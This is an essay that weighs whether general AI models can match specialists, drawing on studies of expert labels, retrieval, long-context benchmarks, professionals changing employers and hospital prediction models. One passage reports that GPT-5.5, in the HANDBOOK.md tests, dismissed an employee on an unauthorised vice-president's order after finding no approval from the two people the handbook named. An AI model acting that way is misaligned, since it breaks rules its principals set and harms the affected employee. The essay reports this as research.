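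The written instructions improved accuracy much more than the training did. Accuracy rose by about 35 points from the bare prompt to the trained model, and about 28 of those points came with the instructions. This split is rough because the 50% for the bare prompt is an average over several models, while the 78.2% with instructions is the best model's score. Still, it suggests that most of what the general models lacked was relational knowledge, which the investors could explain when asked. The last 6.5 points, which came with training, are the best candidate for judgement that the investors could show but not describe, though better-written instructions might capture some of that too.

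### How the labels were made

Experts' time is expensive, so the researchers first bought labels from vendors whose workers were not experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly, and many of the labels were wrong. To find the doubtful ones, the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels and tested it on the same documents. If its answer differed from the vendors' label, either the document was hard or the label was wrong, so an investor judged the case. The final test used separate documents.

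This method finds scattered mistakes better than consistent ones. Suppose the workers mislabel 200 of 1,000 articles, 150 through carelessness and 50 by following a wrong rule, such as marking every stock market debut as interesting. The model can't learn a pattern from carelessness, so its predictions will differ from many of those 150 labels, and those articles will go to an investor. But it can easily learn the wrong rule. If it does, its predictions will match the 50 bad labels, and no investor will see them.

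Under this scheme, investors corrected only the examples where the model's label differed from an ordinary person's, so much of the "expert judgement" in the training data came from ordinary people.

### Two readings of the result

The result supports the general-capability view in one way. The investors couldn't fully describe their judgement, but a model learned some of it from examples, as Autor's account of machine learning would predict. It was an ordinary open model and didn't need on-the-job training at Bridgewater. If training on examples works for other kinds of judgement, tacit knowledge may matter a good deal and still be fairly easy for an AI system to acquire.

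On the other reading, general capability and public text weren't enough. The strongest general models scored about 50% on tasks that investors find trivial, and even with expert instructions they stayed below the 80% the investors wanted. The researchers also found GPT-5.4 only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2, though two neighbouring versions are weak evidence of a trend. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's own version of the report, credits the improvement to the firm's private labels, "not merely public financial text".

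Both readings seem right, because they answer different questions. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a model can learn this judgement from examples, and that the general models of early 2026 hadn't learned it from public text. It doesn't support the stronger claim that only Bridgewater's labels could have taught it. The training method mattered as much as the labels. When the researchers removed any one of three parts of the method, accuracy fell to between 72% and 75%, below the best frontier model with good instructions. They also didn't train a frontier model on the same labels, and such a model might have done better still.

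There are other reasons for caution. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the companies tested their own model and have an interest in the result. Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used. The researchers don't report how often two investors agree with each other, so some of the remaining 15% of errors may be on documents that investors would also disagree about. Half of the tasks involve finding boilerplate, which is useful but isn't what most people mean by an investor's judgement.

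It is also unclear whether the model learned about investing or about Bridgewater. An investor elsewhere who buys shares in small companies might find those stock market debuts interesting. To test this, investors at several other firms could label the same documents. If the trained model agreed with them as often as it agrees with Bridgewater's investors, it would have learned something the profession shares.

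General models could probably learn the same judgement if their developers had the labels. The Decoder points out that developers may not get them, because a company that hands over its most valuable data may end up competing with a product built on it.

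## Can missing knowledge be supplied at the moment of use?

Written instructions from Bridgewater's experts greatly improved general models without any extra training. If the general-capability view is right, a capable model with the right documents should not only improve but perform like a specialist.

A model's failure is only weak evidence against the view if it failed because a search returned the wrong documents, but stronger evidence if it had the right page and still did the job badly.

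### How retrieval works

Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, used a fairly typical set-up. The software first split the documents into passages of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words (a token is a word or part of one). Each passage overlapped the next by 50 tokens, so a sentence at the boundary usually stayed whole in one of them.

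An embedding model then converts each passage into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. These lists form the index. When a question comes in, the software converts it the same way and looks for the passages whose lists are closest to its own.

Next, the software ranks the candidates. Buskila's ranking gave a weight of 0.6 to similarity in meaning and 0.4 to shared words. A passage that scores 0.8 for meaning and 0.3 for words gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. It ranks below one that scores 0.7 and 0.6, which gets 0.66. The software then gave the model the question, the top three passages, and a note that the passages might be irrelevant, and the model answered.

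Retrieval can fail at each step. Splitting a document into passages can separate a drug's dose from the warning about kidney disease in the next paragraph, and the software can retrieve a passage that closely resembles the question but doesn't answer it. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check each stage of the process for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of licensing exams. The software retrieved 16 passages per question. On average only 22% of them were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. GPT-4o then cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per question. The share of its answers free of factual errors fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it.

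The researchers improved the results by training a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages, and by having the software search again using the model's first answer as the query. With these changes, GPT-4o scored 6.6 points higher on the hardest of five exams than it did without retrieval, but it gained nothing on the three exams where it already scored above 85%.

### When retrieval makes a model worse

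Suppose the software finds the right passage 90% of the time and the model uses it correctly 90% of the time. When the software doesn't find it, the model answers correctly 50% of the time. Accuracy is then:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

That is a large improvement for a model that scores 50% on its own, but a model that already answers correctly 88% of the time does better without documents.

A failed search leaves the wrong passages in this second model's input. Whether retrieval helps the model depends on how much those passages distract it. The table varies the amount of distraction and keeps both 90% figures the same.

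| | Correct without retrieval | Correct when the search fails | Correct overall with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows little | 50% | 50% | 86% |
| Model that knows a lot, not distracted | 88% | 88% | 89.8% |
| Model that knows a lot, somewhat distracted | 88% | 70% | 88% |
| Model that knows a lot, badly distracted | 88% | 50% | 86% |

The better-informed model can gain about 2 points at most, and it loses if wrong passages push its accuracy below 70%. Retrieval is therefore most useful for facts a model couldn't have learned, such as yesterday's court ruling or a patient's record, and for facts its developers deliberately removed.

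Distraction is a problem, at least for older models. Before comparing clinical tools, some of the NYU researchers added irrelevant details to medical exam questions. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this hurt the models' performance. Neither retrieval nor medical fine-tuning fixed the problem, and sometimes they made it worse.

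The researchers suggest that language models lack the logical mechanisms to tell relevant from irrelevant clinical information. That claim seems too strong. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 97% of GPT-4o's statements were correct when it cited a relevant passage and 95% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 94% and 86%.

A retrieved passage can also be false. *ClashEval* (2024) reports that leading models of the time often replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one from the retrieved text, though less often when the wrong answer was implausible. Those models are now several generations old.

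### Retrieval or fine-tuning?

Buskila used all 1,273 questions in MedQA's test set to compare the two ways of adding medical knowledge. The general model was Gemma 3 and the fine-tuned one was MedGemma, both in versions with only 4 billion parameters.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Fine-tuning added almost 7 points, while retrieval made no significant difference to either model. The retrieved passages corrected 156 of Gemma's answers but turned 145 correct ones wrong.

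This result can't be generalized to all retrieval. The passages came from explanations of answers in another medical exam, and a model this small may struggle to read three of them while working out a case. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that retrieval from textbooks significantly improved results on the same exam.

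Retrieval helped far more in a study of Chinese law. *Legal-R1* (2026) reports that retrieval doubled the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small general model, from 28% to 56%. A system that could search several times reached 60%. It searched once or twice for questions about legal knowledge and three or four times for harder tasks such as advising a client. Small models probably know little Chinese law, so they have a lot to gain from looking it up. Legal questions also tend to depend on the wording of a particular provision, whereas medical exam questions usually require combining several findings.

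*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) sorts errors into failed searches, faulty reasoning and invented facts. Retrieval quality mattered most to overall performance, and failed searches caused most of the invented facts. These results support the general-capability view because they suggest that models can usually work with the right legal passage once they have it.

### Putting the whole document in the input

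A developer can avoid the search by giving the model all the relevant material. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models can learn new rules this way. Experts prepared 500 sets of material that models were very unlikely to have seen, such as the laws and precedents of an invented country, and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, fully solved 23.7% of the tasks. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1%.

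Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, tested GPT-5.1 on tasks that had about 17 criteria on average, all of which an answer had to meet. The model met 76% of the individual criteria. The researchers also tried twelve methods, including retrieval and self-checking, but none raised the share of solved tasks by more than a percentage point. Better searching couldn't help much, since the model already had everything it needed.

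The model often missed small, local rules in the material. In one example, the material requires the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" in a log whenever an event number is missing. A model that detects the gap but omits the label fails the task. Of the answers that failed on a single criterion, 75% failed on a local rule of this kind. Such rules make up at least 55% of all the criteria, which makes the 75% figure less striking.

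The user's request implied fewer than a quarter of these rules, but nearly all of them were somewhere in the material. Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to list the rules before starting and check its draft against the list. The lists covered 94% of the rules the graders checked, and the share of solved tasks rose from 22.6% to 28.1%. GPT-5.1 could find most of the rules but didn't reliably look for them unless told to.

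Models can also find a rule and then break it. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks in fictional companies, each with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. In June 2026 the best models met every criterion in about 22% of attempts. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who wasn't one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt it looked for authorisation from the two named people, found none and dismissed the employee anyway.

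A new employee might obey the vice-president too. But GPT-5.5 already had the rule, so more documents wouldn't have helped. This also isn't good evidence for the specialised-expertise view, because following instructions is part of general capability (G in the formula). It suggests that the models of mid-2026 didn't yet have enough general capability for this kind of work.

### Searching a patient's record

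Doctors rarely get all the relevant information in one document. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that helps a model search a patient's record step by step. One part keeps a list of possible diagnoses and gives each a probability. Other parts fetch sections of the record or search the medical literature.

A controller lets the model stop only when its uncertainty is low enough and it has opened enough of the record. The controller measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each diagnosis. H is 1 when two diagnoses are equally likely and 0.47 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%. In a case of intestinal bleeding, a small model tried to stop when H was 1.16, just above the limit of 1.15. The controller made it continue, and it reached the right diagnosis.

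The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses on 100 cases from the *JAMA* family of medical journals.

| | Multiple choice, model alone | Multiple choice, EviDx | Open-ended, model alone | Open-ended, EviDx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 66 | 42 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 63 | 41 | 44 |
| Ministral3-8B | 19 | 46 | 21 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 44 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 17 | 31 | 3 | 3 |

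The three small models improved a lot when they could choose from a list of diagnoses, but hardly at all without one. On two other sets of cases, their multiple-choice gains were only 3 to 9 points. The list includes the right diagnosis, so the model only has to check each option against the evidence. Without the list, the model has to think of a disease before it can look for signs of it. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the added structure can't fully compensate for medical knowledge that the base model lacks.

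The larger models gained 2 to 10 points on open-ended diagnosis across the three sets, so structure helps a model that already knows a lot of medicine. But each set had only 100 cases, so chance could explain many of the smaller gains.

The system could search the medical literature throughout, so the small models' problem wasn't a lack of access to published facts. A doctor or a model must already have some domain knowledge to know what to search for, even though such knowledge is supposed to be something anyone can look up.

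### Written skills

Documents can also explain how to do a task. For AI agents, a skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with templates or small programs, that the agent opens when needed. At first, the agent's input usually includes only a short description of each skill, so a large collection takes up little space.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and software on 87 tasks, with and without skills written by people who knew the field. The skills had to cover a whole class of problems and couldn't contain the answer to the task. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% overall, and from 19.1% to 33.3% in finance and economics. Kimi K2.6 with skills did slightly better than GPT-5.5 without them.

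On ordinary tasks the gain is probably smaller, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

Three of the agents also wrote their own skills before starting work. They did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills, partly because they confidently wrote some things that were wrong. GPT-5.1's lists of rules had helped it on *CL-bench*, but it took those rules from material in its input, whereas these agents had no expert text to work from.

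The experts' folders therefore seem to have contained procedural knowledge that the models lacked or couldn't recall. This supports the specialised-expertise view, since that knowledge made a big difference. It also suggests that such knowledge is easy to pass on, because the models got it from a few pages of text without any training. But experts can write down only some of what they know, as Bridgewater found, and even with skills the agents failed about half of the tasks.

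### Rules and judgement

In *CL-bench*, models did much better at finding and applying provisions in a set of regulations than at giving legal advice, which meant deciding who was involved, what the evidence was worth and which principles mattered. All ten models solved more than 29% of the regulation tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. For one model, the gap between the two kinds of task was more than 25 points. The models had all the material they needed in both cases, so text seems to supply rules better than it supplies the ability to weigh a case. The marking may explain a little of the difference, because tasks in the category that includes legal advice have about two more criteria on average.

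Retrieval is also good at supplying sources to cite, which is probably why legal research products had better citations than ChatGPT in 2025. Choosing the right source is harder. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models questions about patients' discharge summaries, and then which sections supported each answer. The models were better at answering than at identifying the evidence.

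Tax work shows how hard it can be to know what to look for. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files. The files contain the client's records but don't list the issues the client may have overlooked, so the agent has to notice those itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model, met at least 95% of the criteria in only 10.8% of its attempts.

### Do better models use documents better?

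Defenders of the general-capability view can reply that these are weaknesses of particular models, and that stronger base models use context better. The best score on *HANDBOOK.md* rose from about 22% in June 2026 to 36% in July, when Panavas and colleagues added Claude Fable 5. On a later leaderboard from Surge AI, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52%. Each task has its own version of the rules, so a model can't do well just by memorising a handbook. The whole benchmark is public, so developers may have trained models on similar tasks, but learning to follow an unfamiliar handbook would be useful in any profession.

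Newer models aren't always better at using supplied knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks on *CL-bench*, fewer than its predecessor GPT-5.1, and Dou and colleagues found that it often violated constraints stated in the material. Stronger models also don't always gain more from written skills. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8 points, while GLM 5.1, which started 13 points lower, gained 26. Opus may have gained less because it already knew more of what the skills contained, in which case the smaller gain isn't a weakness.

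Newer models are also getting better at working out what a task requires. The healthcare tasks in *DAYJOB* are designed to leave the agent to decide what needs doing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 4.4% of them, its later GPT-6 Astra passed 28.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 48.3%. Knowing what to look for may depend more on general capability than the tax results suggest, though developers could also have bought a lot of healthcare training data between those releases.

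## How much professional skill is tied to one institution?

A newcomer to a hospital or law firm can't learn from documents what the institution has never written down. Economists have tried to measure how much this unwritten knowledge matters by following professionals who change employers or work in several places at once.

In *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), the economist Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which does so mainly at the firm that provides it. A surgeon can use a new way of stitching an artery at any hospital, but knowing whom to phone for an operating room at short notice is useful at only one. Becker argued that employers in a competitive labour market will pay for specific training but not for general training, because a rival can hire a worker who has general training. *The Theory of Human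 Capital Revisited* (2002) adds that an employer who can offer specific training also has a reason to pay for some general training.

Economists use the term "firm-specific human capital" for what a worker gains from specific training. It includes institutional knowledge (I in the formula), but also practice at working with particular people, which may be impossible to write down.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

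In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2003) studied coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon grafts a piece of vein or artery around a blockage near the heart. Their data covered every such operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. Most surgeons were contractors, while the nurses and technicians usually worked for one hospital.

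A surgeon who operates at two hospitals in the same month has the same training and talent at both. Comparing the surgeon's results at the two hospitals avoids a common problem with studies of people who change jobs, because those people also gain experience as time passes.

Huckman and Pisano estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital from how many bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter at that hospital and at others. They adjusted for how ill the patient was and for the surgeon's and hospital's earlier death rates. Ten more operations at the same hospital were associated with about 10% lower odds of death, while ten more at other hospitals were associated with 0.3% lower odds, which is indistinguishable from no effect. They reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2006, according to the abstract quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009).

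The estimate for experience at other hospitals is imprecise, and its margin of error includes a benefit of about 9%. The two effects differ significantly, so the data show that experience elsewhere helps less than experience at the same hospital, but it may still help.

The loss is also fairly small. Huckman and Pisano considered a surgeon with a typical patient death rate of 3%, who does 60% of operations at one hospital and 40% at others. Moving all the operations to the main hospital would cut the death rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If every surgeon in the state did this, there would be about 12 fewer deaths a year, out of roughly 600. One surgeon in the study had a death rate of 0.7% at one hospital and 6.8% at another, but those rates reflect one death in 143 operations and five in 74, and the researchers chose the example for its contrast.

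### Knowledge, influence or teamwork?

A surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may be able to demand the best anaesthetist. Huckman and Pisano controlled for this influence using a rough measure, each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. The estimated benefit of local experience fell by about a fifth but remained statistically significant. The difference between local and outside experience was no longer significant, so influence may explain part of the result.

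Knowledge of ordinary facts about the hospital, such as where the equipment is and which forms to sign, seems a weaker explanation. Surgeons who worked at several hospitals in one quarter usually did so in the next, so most of them had plenty of time to learn these things and would hardly forget them after a few quiet months. They might, however, get out of practice with a particular team, and experienced surgical teams can often work with very little talking.

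Other studies suggest that familiar colleagues matter. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, used Medicare records for two heart procedures. Fewer patients died when the doctor who performed the procedure had worked more with the doctors who looked after the patient in hospital. A one-standard-deviation increase in shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10% to 14%.

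Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014), in *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, found that patients did better when nurses had more education and when they had more experience on that unit. Bringing in new or temporary nurses, or losing experienced ones, lowered productivity by more than the change in the nurses' skill and experience could explain. *Team Formation and Performance* reports a similar benefit outside hospitals, where patients had lower costs and no discernible loss of quality when their primary care doctors referred to a smaller group of specialists.

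Selection could still explain some of the surgeons' results. Doctors may refer more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where that surgeon already does well. Huckman and Pisano used the number of operations in the previous quarter to reduce this problem, but a surgeon who had suited one hospital from the start would have been busy there in both quarters. They say their data can't distinguish a good initial match from learning to work together.

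### Star analysts who change banks

Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 stock and bond analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in their field, based on a poll of professional investors. Analysts who change banks usually stay in New York, cover the same industry and serve the same clients. Most people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

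After a move, performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The effect varied widely by type of move.

| Move | Share of moves | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | The largest fall |
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | Lower for two years, then level with analysts who had stayed put |
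| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | No significant fall, but no improvement |

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) confirm this pattern in *Can They Take It With Them* and add that analysts who moved with teammates had no significant decline either.

Everyone who moved lost the use of what they knew about their old bank, so that loss alone can't explain why some analysts' performance fell and others' didn't. Analysts who moved to a smaller bank also lost support. One who left Merrill Lynch spent three days getting information that an assistant there would have found in less than an hour. Moves between similar banks are a better measure of institutional knowledge because resources stayed roughly the same. Analysts who made these moves took two years to recover, much longer than the few weeks expected under the general-capability view if such knowledge is easy to acquire, but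 they did replace what they had lost.

The results for teams again suggest that colleagues matter more than facts about the firm. Selection is a problem here too, because a bank that hires a whole team may be unusually keen to make the analyst succeed. Some analysts may also move at their peak, when their ranking would soon have dropped even if they had stayed.

Investors ranked analysts not only on the quality of their research but also on service and accessibility, which may suffer when a bank has fewer salespeople. New colleagues also sometimes avoided the highly paid newcomer and withheld information. An analyst could therefore do worse after changing banks without having become less skilled.

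Groysberg and colleagues also tracked leading corporate lawyers and say that these lawyers performed worse after changing firms, but give no figures. Lawyers might lose less than analysts if their clients follow them, or more if they move to an unfamiliar court.

### What newcomers don't know

Some local knowledge is easy to write down, while some goes out of date before anyone updates the document.

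| Local knowledge | Could someone write it down? | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Which drugs a hospital stocks | Yes, and the pharmacy already has a list | Shortages and new contracts |
| What the codes in a record system mean | Yes, though staff may use a field for something its designers never intended | Software updates and changing habits |
| A judge's habits | Mostly, from past rulings and lawyers' notes | A new judge, or a change of mind |
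| Whose approval a decision really needs | Yes, but the firm may not want to admit that it ignores its official procedure | One person leaving or going on holiday |
| Which colleagues and suppliers to trust | Partly, but few people would put it in a shared file | A single broken promise |

An AI system connected to the right databases could look up the drugs, the codes and much of what a judge tends to do. Approval routes and trust are harder to look up, because people have reasons not to write them down. Old emails might show who really approves a contract, but they would be out of date once that person changed jobs.

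### Finding local legal help

Current models are much better at explaining the law than at telling people where to get legal help. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes an evaluation of 23 models by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures. The published part has 252 scenarios involving the law of six US states. GPT-5 played a person with a legal problem, and each model could ask questions and search the web before giving its advice. An automated grader checked the conversation against expert-written criteria.

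The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% when they had to identify a specific service, such as a local legal aid group or a court's self-help centre. All but two systems included a national directory in at least 70% of their final answers, so users may have to work out which listed programme serves their area.

Much of the missing information is probably public, so this is weaker evidence for the importance of institutional knowledge than it looks. Legal aid groups generally want people to find them, and the models could search the web. Under the definitions used here, a published address is domain knowledge even if it is useful in only one county. The models may have searched badly or chosen a national directory because local details go out of date.

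An experienced legal aid worker might also know which office has room for another client this week. That is closer to institutional knowledge, and it matters because legal aid organisations turned away 49% of requests, according to a 2022 study cited by EconoTimes. The article gives no scores for human advisers, so we can't tell whether a lawyer from another state would have done better than the models.

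### Missing context or poor judgement?

An AI system may fail at a hospital because it lacks local information or because it misjudges the information it has. An early study, *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), seemed to show how much the hospital matters. The researchers trained a small language model on notes from four hospitals in one New York health system to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

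The model's score is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a patient who returned than to one who didn't, so guessing scores 50%. On new patients from late 2021, the model scored 74.6% at the largest hospital and 51.2% at the smallest. When the researchers trained the prediction model only on the smallest hospital's notes, which were about 2% of the examples, its score there rose to 57.2%. Adding similar notes from other hospitals didn't help.

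The model's score may have depended as much on when the notes were written as on which hospital they came from. At the same small hospital, the model trained on all four hospitals' notes scored 70.9% on a random sample of notes from the years it had trained on. Some of those notes may have been about patients whose other notes were in the training data, but the hospital or its patients may also have changed. The model had only 109 million parameters, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems, although their local knowledge can also go out of date.

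In a newer study, *Large Language Models for the Prediction of Hospital Discharge*, Bell, Guzman and colleagues gave a general model, Llama 3.3-70B, recent notes on patients at a large teaching hospital and asked it whether each would go home that day. Four reviewers then sorted 202 of its errors by cause.

In 24 cases, the model predicted a discharge that didn't happen. The reviewers attributed these errors to unfamiliar discharge protocols, patients' wishes, and sparse or outdated notes. In the other 178, the model predicted that the patient would stay, but the patient went home. It was too cautious, gave too much weight to events early in the stay or to the complexity of the surgery, and confused care that needs a hospital bed with care that doesn't.

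Bell and colleagues conclude that models need knowledge of the particular institution and specialty, but their error counts suggest that poor judgement was the bigger problem, since 88% of the errors seem to come mainly from misreading information the model had. Judgement and local knowledge are hard to separate here, because hospitals differ in when they think a patient is well enough to leave. Adding a sentence about when each surgical team usually sends patients home might have prevented many of the overly cautious errors, but the reviewers didn't test that.

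The AI agents in the HANDBOOK.md tests had the whole handbook, so missing documents can't explain their failures. In a real office, an agent could fail because it lacks context or because it reasons poorly. To separate these causes, researchers could give the same agent the same job twice, once with only the official documents and once with a long-serving employee's notes as well. Any improvement would come from the context in the notes. The remaining errors would come from poor reasoning, or from things the employee knew but couldn't explain. Bridgewater's experiment came close to this, but only for sorting documents.

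### Could an AI system learn on the job?

A new employee learns how a workplace operates by reading, watching, asking questions and making mistakes. An AI system with access to a firm's records could read more of them in a day than an employee does in a year. But a language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so the system would need to store notes or go through more training to keep what it learned from one task to the next.

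Reading isn't enough if the system doesn't notice what information it lacks. According to Sehwag, the Singapore legal benchmark partly tests whether a system can recognise when information is missing and when to ask for it. In Ling's medical experiment, GPT-5.5 often asked for the wrong facts. A model with that weakness might work in an office for months without asking who really approves the contracts.

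Some feedback, such as whether a patient returns within 30 days, also takes time however fast the software is. But one system could follow patients on every ward at once, so it might learn a hospital's patterns sooner than a doctor who sees only some of those patients.

Learning to work as a team is harder to speed up, because the other members have to learn too. Nurses would need to find out when they can rely on the system and which mistakes it tends to make. If the developer then replaces the model, the new one can use the old one's notes, but what the nurses learned about the old model's weaknesses may no longer apply.

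People also tell a trusted colleague things they wouldn't put in an email that software could search. Some of the star analysts' new colleagues withheld information from them, and staff who think an AI system will replace them have at least as much reason to withhold it from the system.

Becker's argument about training suggests that AI developers have good reason to teach their models a profession, but much less reason to teach them about any one workplace. A developer can sell better legal reasoning to thousands of firms, but knowledge of one county court is worth little to most of them. Hospitals and law firms will probably have to provide and pay for workplace-specific training themselves, by opening their records and giving staff time to correct the system.

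## On which expert tasks do purpose-built AI systems still win?

NYU Langone, whose researchers found that general models outperformed two clinical assistants, has also trained a model on its own patients' records. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* that this model, Lang1, is better than general models many times its size at predicting what will happen to patients. The findings are compatible because answering a doctor's question is a different task from predicting which patients will return to the hospital within a month.

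### Predicting what happens to patients

Lang1 comes in sizes of 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The NYU team trained it from scratch on 80 billion tokens of hospital notes mixed with 627 billion tokens of internet text. They then fine-tuned it on labelled notes to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days of going home, whether they would die in hospital, how long they would stay, how serious their long-term illnesses were, and whether the insurer would refuse to pay. The test notes were from 2024, later than the training notes.

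The team scored the models by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure also used in the readmission study at four New York hospitals. For readmission, AUROC is how often a model gives a higher risk to a patient who returned than to one who didn't. Suppose a model gave risks of 70% and 30% to two patients who returned, and 50%, 20% and 10% to three who didn't. It ranked five of the six possible pairs correctly (it got 30% against 50% wrong), so its AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing scores 50%. AUROC only measures the ranking, so the model would still score 83% if it halved every risk.

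Without fine-tuning, both general and medical models scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, predicting deaths in hospital, the best model reached 94.2%. Lang1's predictions were close to chance before fine-tuning, so training on billions of words of hospital notes had done almost nothing to help it predict these outcomes. The improvement came from fine-tuning on labeled examples, as these AUROC percentages for the 1-billion-parameter version show.

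| Fine-tuned on | Readmission | Death in hospital | Length of stay | Long-term illness | Insurance refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 56 | 55 | 54 | 43 |
| Readmission | 77 | 84 | 64 | 77 | 57 |
| Insurance refusal | 50 | 30 | 52 | 51 | 87 |
| All five tasks | 76 | 95 | 76 | 90 | 88 |

Training on readmission labels alone greatly improved predictions of death, probably because both outcomes depend on how ill the patient is. Training on insurance refusals helped with almost no other task. It even made the model rank patients' risk of death roughly backwards, perhaps because insurers seldom refuse to pay for someone who is dying.

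*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* reports that Lang1, a model with 1 billion parameters, beat two general models by 3.64 to 6.75 points when all three were fine-tuned, though one of the general models was 70 times larger. Its lead over the best untuned model on each task ranged from 1.66 points for predicting deaths to 23.66 for predicting insurance denials. A revised version of the paper has the same main findings.

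The comparison favours Lang1 in some ways. The largest fine-tuned rival needed too much memory for full training, so the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, but they trained all of Lang1's. The untuned rivals included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are now old. The fine-tuned models were also given only the first 512 tokens of each note, although the average discharge note in the data had about 1,000 words. A frontier model of late 2026 could process the whole note and the patient's earlier records, but we can't tell from this study how well it would do.

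Still, small models trained on hospital text were also ahead in earlier work, though on different tasks. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with only 345 million parameters did much better than general models that relied on prompts alone.

Very little of what Lang1 learned seems to be specific to one institution. On readmissions at a Boston hospital, it scored 66.4% after fine-tuning on NYU's labels and 67.7% after fine-tuning on Boston's own, a difference within the margin of error. Boston supplied far fewer examples, so local training might add more at a hospital with more data.

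### A second case, with a suspicious score

In *ReMedi*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gap. They started with a 7-billion-parameter medical model and had it predict what would happen to patients and explain its predictions. When it kept getting a case wrong, they gave it the real outcome as a hint, asked for an explanation that led to that outcome, and threw out any explanation that mentioned the hint. They then trained the model to prefer the explanations that led to correct predictions.

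One example involves three patients with appendicitis. One had no other illness, one had asthma and one had cancer, and only the patient with cancer returned to hospital. The original model wrongly predicted that the patient with asthma would return too. After training, the model rated stable asthma as adding little risk. A junior doctor might learn this from a few months on a ward, though a textbook could also teach it.

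The final version predicted readmission within 15 days with 91.5% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from 2025, reached at most 62.8%. Half of the patients in this dataset returned, compared with about 11% within 30 days at NYU. In most of the set-ups, Gemini predicted that nearly everyone would return. That error greatly lowers accuracy even if the model ranks patients well, and adding a sentence about how many patients usually return might have partly corrected it.

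ReMedi's own score is also hard to believe. It correctly classified every test patient who didn't return, while Lang1, with far more training examples, reached an AUROC of only 77% for readmission. The records may contain information that reveals whether a patient returned.

### Medical event models

A hospital note usually ends before anyone knows the outcome, which is probably why Lang1 needed labels. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* by training on coded events instead of prose. Their Comet models, which the medical records company Epic built with Microsoft and others, learned from the timelines of 118 million patients. Each diagnosis, prescription, test result or gap in time is an event, and the model learns to predict the next one. A return to hospital is also an event, so ordinary pre-training already includes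 the outcomes.

Comet estimates a risk by simulating the patient's future many times and counting how often the event happens. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) warns against treating that count as a real probability. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a readmission, someone still has to check whether about 60% of such patients are readmitted. A model may also rely on administrative codes, such as those for discharge, rather than on the patient's illness.

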